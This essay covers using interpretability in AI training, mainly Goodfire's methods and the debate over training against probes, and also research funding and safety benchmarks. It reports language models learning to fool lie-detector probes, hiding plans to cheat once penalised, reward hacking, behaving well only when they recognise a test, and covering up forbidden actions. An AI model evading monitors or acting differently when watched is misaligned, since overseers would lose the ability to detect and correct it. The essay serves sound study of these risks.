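When Goodfire raised its first $7 million, it described its mission as advancing humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems and said it would make models more interpretable and editable. In February 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, presents two lines of business. One is scientific discovery, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease by studying what a biological model has learned. The other is *intentional design*, which means using interpretability to shape and monitor models. Goodfire says it is beginning to put more effort into the training side of intentional design.

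Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, gave the reasons in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay the company published the same day. Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again, without seeing what the model learns from any particular example. McGrath wants to watch that learning as it happens and correct it, so that models come to share human values. He also expects the method to need less data and make much better use of computing power.

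His example is a text in which a model solves arithmetic problems while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts teaches both habits. To separate them, Goodfire uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes each set of activations as a combination of a few directions, or features, chosen from a long list. Many features correspond to something a person can name. If dᵢ is the direction of feature i, aᵢₜ its strength at token t, and gₜ the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations there, then

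cᵢ = meanₜ [ aᵢₜ (dᵢ · gₜ) ]

estimates how strongly the text pushes on that feature. In McGrath's example, features for pirate speech and mathematics appear on the list, and so do irrelevant ones, such as a fondness for sentences that start with "So".

McGrath reports that deleting the pirate part of the gradient eventually fails. Training on the texts still rewards pirate speech, so gradient descent produces it in another way. He cites preventative steering as one alternative. This method adds the unwanted direction to the activations during training, which makes the model talk like a pirate without any change to its weights. Training then pushes the weights less towards pirate speech, and the researchers remove the added direction afterwards. Goodfire calls the principle "not fighting backprop" (short for backpropagation).

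McGrath acknowledges that the techniques so far handle fairly simple behaviours, and that a developer could remove the pirate accent by other means, such as collecting pairs of answers with and without it. In September 2026 Ai2, a non-profit AI laboratory, described a later, more practical application, in which Goodfire used Ai2's open training data and tools to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. Goodfire then tested targeted fixes that kept the broader gains in capability.

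### The argument for a held-out test

Machine-learning researchers test models on data kept out of training, because a model that has trained on the test questions may score well without having learned the subject. Many safety researchers want to treat interpretability the same way. A lie detector that reads a model's activations is useful to an auditor partly because nothing in training has rewarded the model for passing it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed using interpretability as a test set in his essay "The Urgency of Interpretability". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique".

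Suppose a model has only two activations, which are (2, 1) when it lies and (−2, −1) when it is honest, and a probe reads only the first. Training against the probe might make the model honest, or it might move the activations for lies to (−2, 1), so that the model keeps lying but the probe no longer detects the lies. A newly fitted probe would still detect them from the second activation. But training against that probe too might move the activations for lies to (−2, −1), where no probe could distinguish them from honest answers.

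Researchers cannot distinguish these outcomes using the old probe's score, so they need to measure the behaviour directly and check whether a newly fitted probe still detects it.

At OpenAI, Bowen Baker and colleagues have already seen something similar in models' written reasoning. When they penalised a model for reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat on a task, it learned to cheat without revealing the plan. Penalising a model based on its activations might not have the same effect, but this result explains why critics expect it to.

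### Why Nanda and Goodfire want to go ahead

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the taboo is premature. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), he points out that safety researchers, including himself and participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, have studied the subject for some time. All training optimises an imperfect proxy for what developers want, and he sees no reason in principle to allow proxies based on outputs but forbid those based on activations. Activations might also show things that outputs don't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it was being watched.

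Nanda also doubts that there is much of a test set to protect yet. He does not trust any existing lie detector and regards the interpretability results in Anthropic's published safety reports as experimental. Even if training broke one kind of probe, other tools might still work.

A critic replied to Nanda's post that there is a reason to treat activations differently. If a developer trains on outputs, an auditor can still check the written reasoning and then the activations, but after training on the activations there may be nothing deeper to check. The critic also expects developers to adopt any useful method until someone proves that it hides misbehaviour, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

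Goodfire replies that its method differs from penalising bad thoughts because its probes evaluate text using a frozen copy of the model, and its other techniques try to remove the reason for learning a habit instead of blocking it. Nanda supports this approach with the general argument that gradient descent tends to take the easiest route, so if good behaviour is easy to learn, a safeguard only has to be harder to evade than good behaviour is to learn. But if the task cannot be done without evading the safeguard, the safeguard has to withstand every evasion that training can find.

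McGrath also suggests using some interpretability tools in training and reserving others for testing. Tools used in training must take little compute because they run millions of times, while an audit before release can use slow and thorough ones. He admits this is untested, and that many of today's tools share assumptions about how networks represent concepts, so training that made one tool unreliable could do the same to several others.

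Steven Byrnes, who wants neuroscientists to study the brain's reward circuits before its learning algorithms, thinks some AI designs could safely connect interpretability to a reward function. He gives human compassion as a comparable case. He made this argument in a comment on *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026), where he took no position on Goodfire or on language models.

### Do probes survive being trained on?

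The first large experiment found that training with a lie detector can lead a model either to be honest or to evade the detector, depending on the details. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a set of 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. They fitted a lie detector on 5% of the conversations and used it to help label the rest, simulating raters who prefer a lie unless the detector exposes it. A truthful answer was worth 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. They then trained versions of Llama, mainly one with 8 billion parameters, on these preferences.

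If the detector catches a fraction p of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns 2(1 − p) − p, or 2 − 3p, on average. That beats honesty only when p is below one-third. But models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries several answers to each question, lied more than 85% of the time once p fell below about three-quarters. They had learned to tell the kinds of lie that the detector misses. When the detector caught 95% of lies, the trained model lied in 8% of its answers.

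Two other training choices made a large difference. One was *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, so the model cannot try out its own lies. With DPO and realistic detectors, deception stayed below 25%. The other was a strong penalty for drifting away from an honest starting model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, increasing this penalty brought deception under GRPO down towards zero.

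This result weakens one of Goodfire's assurances, because it shows that a frozen copy is not enough protection by itself. The lie detector also read the original model's activations, and no gradient passed through it, but the trained models still found wording that fooled it. Goodfire's task was less likely to cause this problem, because its reward never deliberately favoured a false correction over a true one, whereas Cundy and Gleave gave extra reward for successful lies.

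Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested whether newly trained probes can still detect toxicity after fine-tuning. They had Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, and used either probes or an ordinary text classifier to choose the least and most toxic reply to each. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The last column gives AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a toxic example higher than a harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

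| Judge of the replies | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. Training on the classifier's choices damaged later probes the most, even though the classifier did not use the model's internals. This was a single run on a small model, so the ranking could be partly due to chance. If the ranking holds, keeping interpretability out of training does not guarantee that a model's activations stay readable.

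The harshest test so far is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen. They put the probe in the loss, where gradient descent can exploit it, with a per-token penalty of max(0, 1 + z). They started with a version of Llama 3 modified to no longer refuse harmful requests and a Mistral model that rarely refused them. With a fixed probe, the models evaded the probe as critics predict. The penalty fell to zero, but the models remained harmful, scoring above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

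When the researchers kept refitting the probe as the models changed, the models became much less harmful. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-14B, honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them, without reducing general ability. After training, fresh probes detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 (0.99 before training) and harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 (0.88 to 0.89 before training).

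Nanda had guessed that regularly refitting the probes would make the method more effective but would eventually produce models that no probe could read. Refitting did make the method more effective, and it has not produced unreadable models at this scale. However, the main test of the fresh probes used prepared examples of harmful and dishonest text, and a model might represent those clearly while hiding a harmful plan of its own.

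The less harmful models almost never refused a request outright. When asked how to make a bomb, one interpreted "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Others often produced broken text. Developers can use a probe to penalise unwanted behaviour without specifying what a model should do instead.

Goodfire reports that its reward probes worked equally well on the original and the trained Gemma, but Prasad and colleagues add that this could change with further training. The models in all these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest models. A more capable model might find evasions that these did not.

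### Selling the method to frontier developers

Some critics object more to Goodfire's business than to the research. In the LessWrong thread *themanxloiner's shortform* (2026), one critic described Goodfire as a lab whose whole value proposition is to measure misalignment and then train against the measurement. The critic also asked how McGrath could promise not to work on self-improving superintelligence without refusing to serve the companies trying to build it.

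McGrath replied that those companies would be "terrible customers". There are only a few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and any of them could copy the technique instead of paying for it. He would endorse using the technique in a frontier training run only after someone had found a strong solution for keeping an independent test. But he declined to rule out such customers. Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools, or methods that help alignment and bring a small, bounded gain in capabilities. He also said that a good alignment technique is worthless unless someone deploys it when it matters.

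The critic answered that the more likely route was for a frontier company to buy Goodfire. Later that year, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* describes the talks as being about an acquisition or a partnership. OpenAI was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches at the time, so the talks do not show that it wanted Goodfire's training methods. Even so, they show that McGrath's commercial argument offers limited reassurance, because a buyer would get those methods with the rest of the company.

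Frontier laboratories have given only partial indications of what they do. Amodei's essay concerns testing, and Anthropic has begun to include interpretability in its safety reports. Nanda wrote in February 2026 that he would be very surprised to see model internals used in frontier training soon, because the laboratories' highly optimised software would be so troublesome to change. A commenter thought that adding a probe to reinforcement learning would take a few days at most, and Nanda conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying". Another point in the discussion was that developers have long used reward models, which are language models with a simple scoring layer on top. This layer is much like a probe on the final activations, though it is applied to a separate model from the one being trained.

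### Faster capabilities and weaker oversight

Using interpretability to train models could speed up capabilities, and it could make models harder to audit. The dispute often merges these two harms, but either can happen without the other. A developer might use probes to train a model to write tidier code, which would make the model more useful, and lie detectors would probably still work on it. Another developer might train a model against a lie detector to make it safer, and end up with a model that is no more capable but can lie undetected. Nanda suspects that uses aimed purely at capabilities will generally damage auditing less than attempts to make models safe, so a person's objections may depend on which harm worries them more.

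There is little evidence so far of a large capability gain. Cheap rewards for tasks that are hard to check would be valuable to any developer, and Prasad and colleagues hope to use theirs to shorten a model's code and reasoning without loss of performance. But their trained model improved by only 10% when it worked unaided. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers found that probes clearly beat ordinary DPO when examples were scarce, but that the two were about equal with 5,000 pairs. Frontier developers can afford far more examples than that, so probes may add little for them. Goodfire's gain is also not a spillover, since improving models was the purpose of the work. A gain would be a spillover if a developer raised performance using probes that safety researchers had built for auditing.

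Oversight can weaken without any gain in performance, and a developer might not notice, because the damaged interpretability tool would give reassuring results. The two harms are hardest to separate with *reward hacking*, where a model gets a high score by cheating, for example by writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. Nanda counts preventing it as both safety and capabilities work. A model that stops cheating is more useful to its developer, but training it to stop would use probes that detect deception, which is what an auditor most needs to detect.

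## How goals, funders and labels change a research programme

A probe that detects deception can help an auditor or feed a training run, and whoever pays for it has a say in which use comes first. Research on minds is expensive, and its funders often want something besides an explanation. This can change a research programme even if nobody decides to end it:

1. A question about minds attracts researchers who want to know the answer.
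2. A funder with another purpose, such as selling software, pays for the work.
3. Projects that improve the funder's systems get more computing power, staff and promotions.
4. Researchers choose their next projects accordingly, and fewer of them work on the original question.

If this account is right, the question should fade slowly, as people change jobs, and faster when the funder is losing to competitors.

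### DeepMind and the study of the brain

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis had recently finished a doctorate in neuroscience, and his research showed that people with damage to the hippocampus struggle to imagine new scenes as well as to remember old ones. Legg had written a thesis on machine superintelligence. In 2010 Hassabis also gave a talk called "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", and in 2012 he urged readers of *Nature* to model the brain's algorithms. In a 2017 review, Hassabis and colleagues added that comparing AI with the brain might also help to explain creativity, dreams and perhaps consciousness. Google DeepMind still lists neuroscience among the fields its founders combined.

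DeepMind's founders treated studying the brain and building intelligence as one project. This made the neuroscience easy to drop, because a company that studies the brain as a means to AGI can stop as soon as something else works better. Google, which bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million or so, had an obvious use for AI but much less use for theories of how the brain works.

For several years the money did pay for neuroscience. Matthew Botvinick, previously a professor at Princeton, led a group whose best-known result appeared in *Nature* in 2020. The temporal-difference rule gives a learner one prediction, which settles at the average reward. In 2017, AI researchers at DeepMind had built agents that learned the whole range of possible rewards, and these played Atari games better. The neuroscientists asked whether brains do something similar. In their model, each dopamine cell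 i has its own prediction Vᵢ and its own error δᵢ = r − Vᵢ, and learns at different rates from good and bad surprises:

Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + αᵢ⁺ δᵢ  if δᵢ is positive

Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + αᵢ⁻ δᵢ  if δᵢ is negative

Suppose the reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. A cell's prediction, Vᵢ, stops drifting when αᵢ⁺(10 − Vᵢ) = αᵢ⁻Vᵢ. If the cell learns equally fast from better-than-expected and worse-than-expected rewards, its prediction settles at 5. If it learns three times as fast from better-than-expected rewards, its prediction settles at 7.5. A reward of 6 should then make the first cell fire more than usual and the second less. The group and colleagues at Harvard found differences of this kind in recordings from mice.

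The idea had come from engineering, and the mouse study did not improve any product. So a company can pay for research that only explains a brain, at least while it has money to spare. Outsiders can't easily tell what became of the group. DeepMind does not seem to have announced closing it, and some members kept publishing about brains, but Botvinick left and took up a fellowship at Yale Law School.

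The company around the group changed more visibly. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Google declared a "code red". In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Alba and Love, 2023). In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive of DeepMind and became chairman. His successor in daily operations works in California and reports to Pichai. Three DeepMind engineers interviewed for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) thought that Google was partly absorbing the laboratory. Google disputes this, and says that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy and that Hassabis will concentrate on science and long-term strategy.

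The clearest sign of pressure comes from AlphaFold, a project that predicts the shapes of proteins and had nothing to do with minds. Two of its creators won a share of a Nobel Prize for it. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reports that DeepMind has dissolved the team after eight years, though a spokesperson said many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reports that the researchers John Jumper and Jonas Adler first joined an internal "Code Strike" team, which Google had set up to catch up with its rivals in AI coding. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science programme, said the strategy had "evolved" from single grand challenges to include general systems that assist scientists.

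DeepMind fits the account fairly well, with two reservations. First, its founders always meant to build AI, so Google did not impose that goal on them. Second, neuroscience may have lost ground at DeepMind because it stopped supplying useful ideas, as Gershman and Patel would expect. The cuts alone do not show whether this was the reason, because a manager who wanted only better products would have made the same cuts as a scientist who had concluded that studying brains no longer helped much.

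### Numenta and Vicarious

Jeff Hawkins, who made a fortune from the PalmPilot handheld computer, wanted a theory of the neocortex. In 2005 he founded Numenta with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George. The company sold software for spotting anomalies in streams of data, and later for running language models faster on ordinary processors. Companies in that position are often tempted to become software businesses, but Hawkins kept the research going. It led to the Thousand Brains theory, in which each cortical column learns its own model of an object and the columns combine their results to identify it. A separate non-profit, the Thousand Brains Project, now continues the work.

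Numenta kept working on the question because the person who asked it also controlled the company and could help pay for the work. But this protection also meant that nobody forced the company to test its theory against deep learning on standard tasks, and the theory has had little influence on the systems most people use.

George left to co-found Vicarious in 2010, and its investors came to include Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg. After its success with CAPTCHAs, Vicarious turned to industrial robots. Alphabet bought it in 2022, put the robotics business into another subsidiary and moved George to DeepMind. George now works at Astera on building AGI from ideas about the brain, which is close to what Vicarious set out to do before it moved into robotics.

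### Do companies fund interpretability for its side effects?

Many of the best-funded interpretability researchers work for the companies whose models they study. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a 2024 LessWrong post, compares them to Apollo engineers. The space race took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak, according to the post because landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon is similar to landing one on a Soviet city. Scientists could tell themselves that they were exploring space, and the post argues that interpretability researchers can likewise believe they are doing pure safety work while their employers get tools for finding inefficiencies inside models. It advises them to ask who will cite their work, instead of whether they can imagine a good use for it.

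The post's only technical evidence is a sentence from the Hyena paper, which tested designs on tasks borrowed from interpretability. Its history is also shaky. One reply points out that less than half of Apollo's budget went on launch vehicles, and that NASA tended to adapt existing military rockets rather than the military adapting NASA's. Another says that the government mainly wanted to impress neutral countries. A company could likewise fund interpretability to look good, since safety teams attract talented staff and reassure regulators whether or not their discoveries improve a product.

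Another argument in the thread is that interpretability teaches people to handle large models, so a young researcher can later move to a well-paid engineering job. Companies know how to judge such work, and may hope that some of their hires will end up improving capabilities. A sceptic found this plausible for junior posts at Anthropic but doubted that anyone at DeepMind hired on that basis. The sceptic also guessed that fewer than half of the company safety staff who work on preventing an AI takeover are funded because their work is directly useful commercially. Someone else suggested instead that interpretability attracts people who already like engineering.

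These are impressions, though some come from people who know the teams. Career records would be better evidence. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, says in its online profile *Neel Nanda* that Nanda has mentored about 50 of its alumni. Counting how many of them now work on capabilities would test the recruitment argument directly.

The simplest explanation in the thread is that interpretability offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, while many other alignment problems offer neither. The commenter who made this point also thinks the field is searching where it is easiest to look rather than where the answers are likely to be. Researchers can therefore drift away from the most important questions without a commercial motive or anyone pushing them.

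### What the teams say, and why people left

Interpretability teams at two competing companies have publicly changed direction. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that DeepMind's team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and would work on safety problems that could be tested on current models. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had aimed mainly at a full account of how models work, and now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

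Both teams give reasons unrelated to sales. DeepMind's researchers were disappointed with their progress. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations. In hindsight, the researchers could not say how useful a given improvement in that score was. The autoencoders often did poorly on practical tasks. For instance, the researchers had expected a probe built on the autoencoder's features to handle unfamiliar data better, but it mostly did not. Lindsey points to growing demand for the work at Anthropic. Newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, and some have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to know what a model was computing when it acted.

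These statements fit half of the account. Useful work did displace the original question, but the teams judged usefulness by how much the work helped safety. The timing also suggests a change of mind at DeepMind more than an order from above, since MATS dates Nanda's pessimism about the ambitious programme to mid-2024, well over a year before the announcement. However, researchers' statements about their own motives are limited evidence, because people may not notice that their employer finds some conclusions more convenient than others. An investigation that explains an embarrassing incident to the public is good for both safety and the company's reputation.

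The new rules make it harder to pursue understanding for its own sake. DeepMind's team still allows curiosity-driven projects, but aims to limit the first exploration to two weeks, after which the researcher looks for a task that can validate the insight. Hubel and Wiesel would have had trouble naming such a task in 1959. Nanda and colleagues would answer that they have seen too much research make no progress, and that even a purely scientific claim should yield testable predictions.

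Several people have since left company safety teams. Josh Engels, who helped write the DeepMind announcement, left in August 2026 for METR, an independent AI evaluator. IT之家's *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Engels had enjoyed the job and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, but thought the risks of advanced AI had become too high. The Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) also reports that Engels warned about the next five years. Alex Turner, who helped develop activation steering, resigned from DeepMind in June over Google's contract with the Pentagon, according to Nolan. Joe Benton also went to METR, from a safety team at Anthropic, though not the interpretability team. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that competition pushes every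 frontier company to underinvest in safety.

The three objected to what the companies were doing as a whole, and none reported that a manager had turned safety research into product work. Their departures are therefore good evidence that some safety researchers distrust their employers, but weak evidence that those employers redirect interpretability research.

In 2025, by contrast, Lee Sharkey and two colleagues moved from the non-profit Apollo Research to Goodfire, a venture-backed company. There they continued to work on breaking a network's weights down into separate mechanisms, which is among the most ambitious kinds of reverse-engineering. Goodfire was paying for this kind of research when DeepMind's safety team was about to give it up.

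### One result under four labels

Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misbehaviour before the model's release in 2025. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction in the activations that corresponded to this recognition, the measured rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

This is a *safety* result because it uncovered behaviour that the tests had missed, and a *science* result because it is evidence about what a model represents. An engineer could call it *debugging*, since someone repaired a test that had stopped working. A manager could call it *product improvement*, since customers want a model that behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it.

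The choice of label matters because it affects when people consider the work finished. The researchers had only a rough understanding of what was happening inside the model, which a scientist would see as a reason to continue. Nanda and colleagues conclude that this partial understanding was enough. They add that the project was not really mechanistic interpretability, even though people with that training were the best ones to do it. They do not much mind what their team is called, but a funder who pays for "interpretability" in the hope of a full explanation could reasonably object to getting a series of successful repairs instead.

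Labels also affect which earlier work researchers read. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe's 2024 paper "Mechanistic?" describes how the word "mechanistic" came to mark a community as well as a method. Chris Olah had introduced the term to distinguish the search for a network's algorithms from older ways of explaining its decisions. Some critics from the older field complain that the newcomers repeated mistakes the field had already documented.

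Even a metaphor can transfer one programme's appeal to another. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compares AI progress to a bus that people can't stop but can steer by choosing the order in which they build things. Goodfire uses the metaphor of steering a bus to describe the much narrower goal of controlling what a model learns in training.

### McDermott's warning about names

In his 1976 essay "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized programmers for giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He called these names *wishful mnemonics* because the programmer still has to show that the part does what its name implies. He suggested calling the part something like G0034, then seeing whether the programmer could persuade anyone that G0034 understands anything. He thought that Newell and Simon's General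 Problem Solver had caused needless excitement through its name alone, and proposed "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

The remedy has worked at least once in recent AI, when Jolicoeur-Martineau dropped the brain-inspired description of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and found a simpler design. (The new description called one of the model's two states "reasoning", which is a wishful name too, so the cure was incomplete.)

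Labels are a particular risk in interpretability, because much of its researchers' work is naming the parts of a network. If a "lie detector" were called "probe 34", people would be prompted to ask what else differs between the honest and dishonest texts it was trained on. The lies might be longer, or mention money more often, and the probe might be detecting that instead. A company executive or regulator who hears only "lie detector" has no reason to ask about such differences.

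McDermott's rule is too strict if it forbids such names altogether. Researchers need hypotheses, and "this head copies earlier patterns" is a more useful one than "head 5.1 does something". A name does little harm when it comes with a test that the head could fail. Olsson and colleagues gave induction heads a name close to the language of psychology, but they also provided such a test, using random tokens.

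### Should AI be a tool for theories of the mind?

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues go further in "Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" (2024). They want cognitive scientists to stop treating AI products as models of people and return to using computation to state theories precisely and find out what follows from them. They call the opposing view *makeism*. A makeist starts from the idea that thinking is computation and infers that people can build a mind in practice, or that building one would explain it. The hope DeepMind's founders had for their single project is close to the second inference.

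Part of the argument is a mathematical proof. Suppose that a learner sees examples of situations s and of how people behave in them, and must produce a program A of limited length. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of those suitable in s, the program needs to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε

for some small but not negligible ε. If one behaviour in twenty is suitable, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and the program has only to do noticeably better. Van Rooij and colleagues show that a method which did this efficiently in every case would also give efficient randomised solutions to a large class of problems, known as NP, that computer scientists believe have none. They conclude that nobody can build human-like cognition by learning from data in any realistic amount of time, and that current systems are "decoys".

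Michael Guerzhoy objected the same year that the proof covers every pattern of behaviour a short program could generate, while engineers have to deal only with the human pattern. Human behaviour may have regularities that make it much easier to learn than the worst case. This is a serious gap, and the theorem gives little reason to expect AI progress to stop.

The advice to cognitive scientists does not depend on the theorem. A system can do what people do by other means, as Pirolli says of Centaur, and building such a system explains little about people. Cognitive scientists who take their models from industry will also tend to study whatever industry has built. But they can use AI as a tool for theory without ignoring industry. The dopamine study began with an algorithm that engineers had designed to play Atari games, and the neuroscientists turned it into a claim about mice that the recordings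 could have refuted.

### What a broad promise can buy

Researchers describe their work broadly because doing so attracts people and money. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* says the early successes of interpretability gave philosophers hope of discovering the fundamentals of cognition, and gave people worried about AI hope of solving alignment by tracing a model's moral reasoning. Tens of millions of dollars followed. In the rocket thread, people who talk to newcomers say that interpretability seems less strange to academics than most alignment research, so it attracts capable people who would not otherwise have joined.

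A research programme that raises broad hopes can suffer later if its results fall short. By 2024 and 2025, methods that had worked on tiny models were giving confusing results on large ones. Potts wrote in August 2025 that colleagues in AI met interpretability research with anything from scepticism to dismissal, at a time when its successes were multiplying. He was writing for a meeting on the next five years of interpretability, organised by Goodfire, a start-up, and Anthropic, an AI developer. Academics took part, but organisers have some influence over which questions seem urgent.

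Funding meant to improve AI sometimes helps neuroscience more. IARPA paid for the MICrONS map of mouse cortex in the hope of improving machine learning, but neuroscientists gained more from it than AI developers did. An intelligence agency would have been much less likely to fund a proposal that promised only to explain the visual cortex. The investors in Flourish and the donors behind Astera are now funding brain research with a similar hope, and they too may end up paying for neuroscience that does little for their AI.

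## Measuring the spillover

Flourish and Astera have announced what they will spend, but there is no published figure for how much research on minds adds to AI capabilities. People have tried to estimate it by counting citations and acknowledgements, removing design features to see how much performance drops, comparing safety scores with general ability scores, and asking experts what would have happened without the research. These methods measure different things, so they can give different results for the same piece of research.

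### Citations and ablations

Citations are easy to count and show that a builder knew about a finding, but they don't show how much it mattered. The announcement of Hyena, for example, credits the induction heads paper along with seven other pieces of research, but gives no basis for assigning interpretability an eighth of the credit or any other share. Citation counts also miss findings that engineers use without citing and work that companies don't publish.

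An ablation removes a feature and measures the actual change in performance. It works best when the borrowed idea is a part of the network, as it was in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. But the results of separate ablations are hard to add up. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, multiplying the savings from the individual changes that Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested predicts a 21.7-fold cut in training computation, but the measured saving from all of them together was 7.9-fold. The changes overlap, so a feature's measured contribution depends on what else is in the model.

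Savings can also depend on scale. In the same experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the recurrent network it replaced, grew from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Ablations on small models can therefore underestimate an idea's value as well as overestimate it.

Interpretability research can influence a model without contributing a part that could be removed from the finished model to measure its effect. For example, it gave H3's designers a reason to test their models for recall.

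### How *Safetywashing* compared safety with general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety tests measure anything other than general ability. If they don't, a company can train a bigger model, see its safety scores rise and announce progress on safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing". Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.

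They needed a single number for general ability, which they built as follows:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning.
2. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that no benchmark counted for more because its scores were more spread out.
3. They found the *first principal component*, which is the set of benchmark weights that makes the models' weighted totals differ from one another as much as possible. If Bᵢⱼ is the rescaled score of model i on benchmark j, and vⱼ is the weight of that benchmark, the model's capabilities score is cᵢ = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ vⱼ.
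4. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, turning the scale round where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and compared the two rankings.

Mixtral 8x22B, a large open model, had a capabilities score of 4.85, while a Qwen model with half a billion parameters had a score of −7.56. The capabilities score alone accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' benchmark results.

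For the comparison they used Spearman's rank correlation. If dᵢ is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are n models without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two, the squared rank differences sum to 2 and ρ is 0.9. The general benchmarks had a mean correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation is hard to distinguish from a capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40% as low.

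| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
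| GCG | Resists harmful requests with a computer-generated suffix | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general ability. The computing power used in training predicted many of the same scores about as well, and its correlation with TruthfulQA scores was 83.1%.

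Measures of *calibration* show how the two properties get mixed up. When a well-calibrated model reports 70% confidence, it is right 70% of the time. One popular measure, the Brier score, adds together a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, whereas a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation. A company could therefore improve a model's Brier score by making the model more knowledgeable, without making it better at judging when it might be wrong.

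### Why a correlation is not a spillover

These figures don't measure spillovers, though they are often relevant to arguments about them. Ren and colleagues compared finished models. Bigger models did better on both kinds of test, so the influence ran from capabilities to safety scores, whereas a spillover runs from safety research to capabilities. TruthfulQA's 81.2% means that scaling will raise a model's score on it, but doesn't show whether people who study truthfulness speed up AI.

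A low correlation doesn't rule out spillover from a research area either. Someone studying jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) might discover a faster way to train models, and a comparison of finished models would not detect it. Ren and colleagues also have no figure for interpretability, the research whose side effects people argue about most. They left out transparency research, the broader field that includes interpretability, because it had no well-established benchmarks.

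The definition of safety can determine whether a correlation is positive or negative. A model that knows more biology will know more about biological weapons, so the WMDP correlation was bound to be negative. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because GPT-2 can't help design a weapon.

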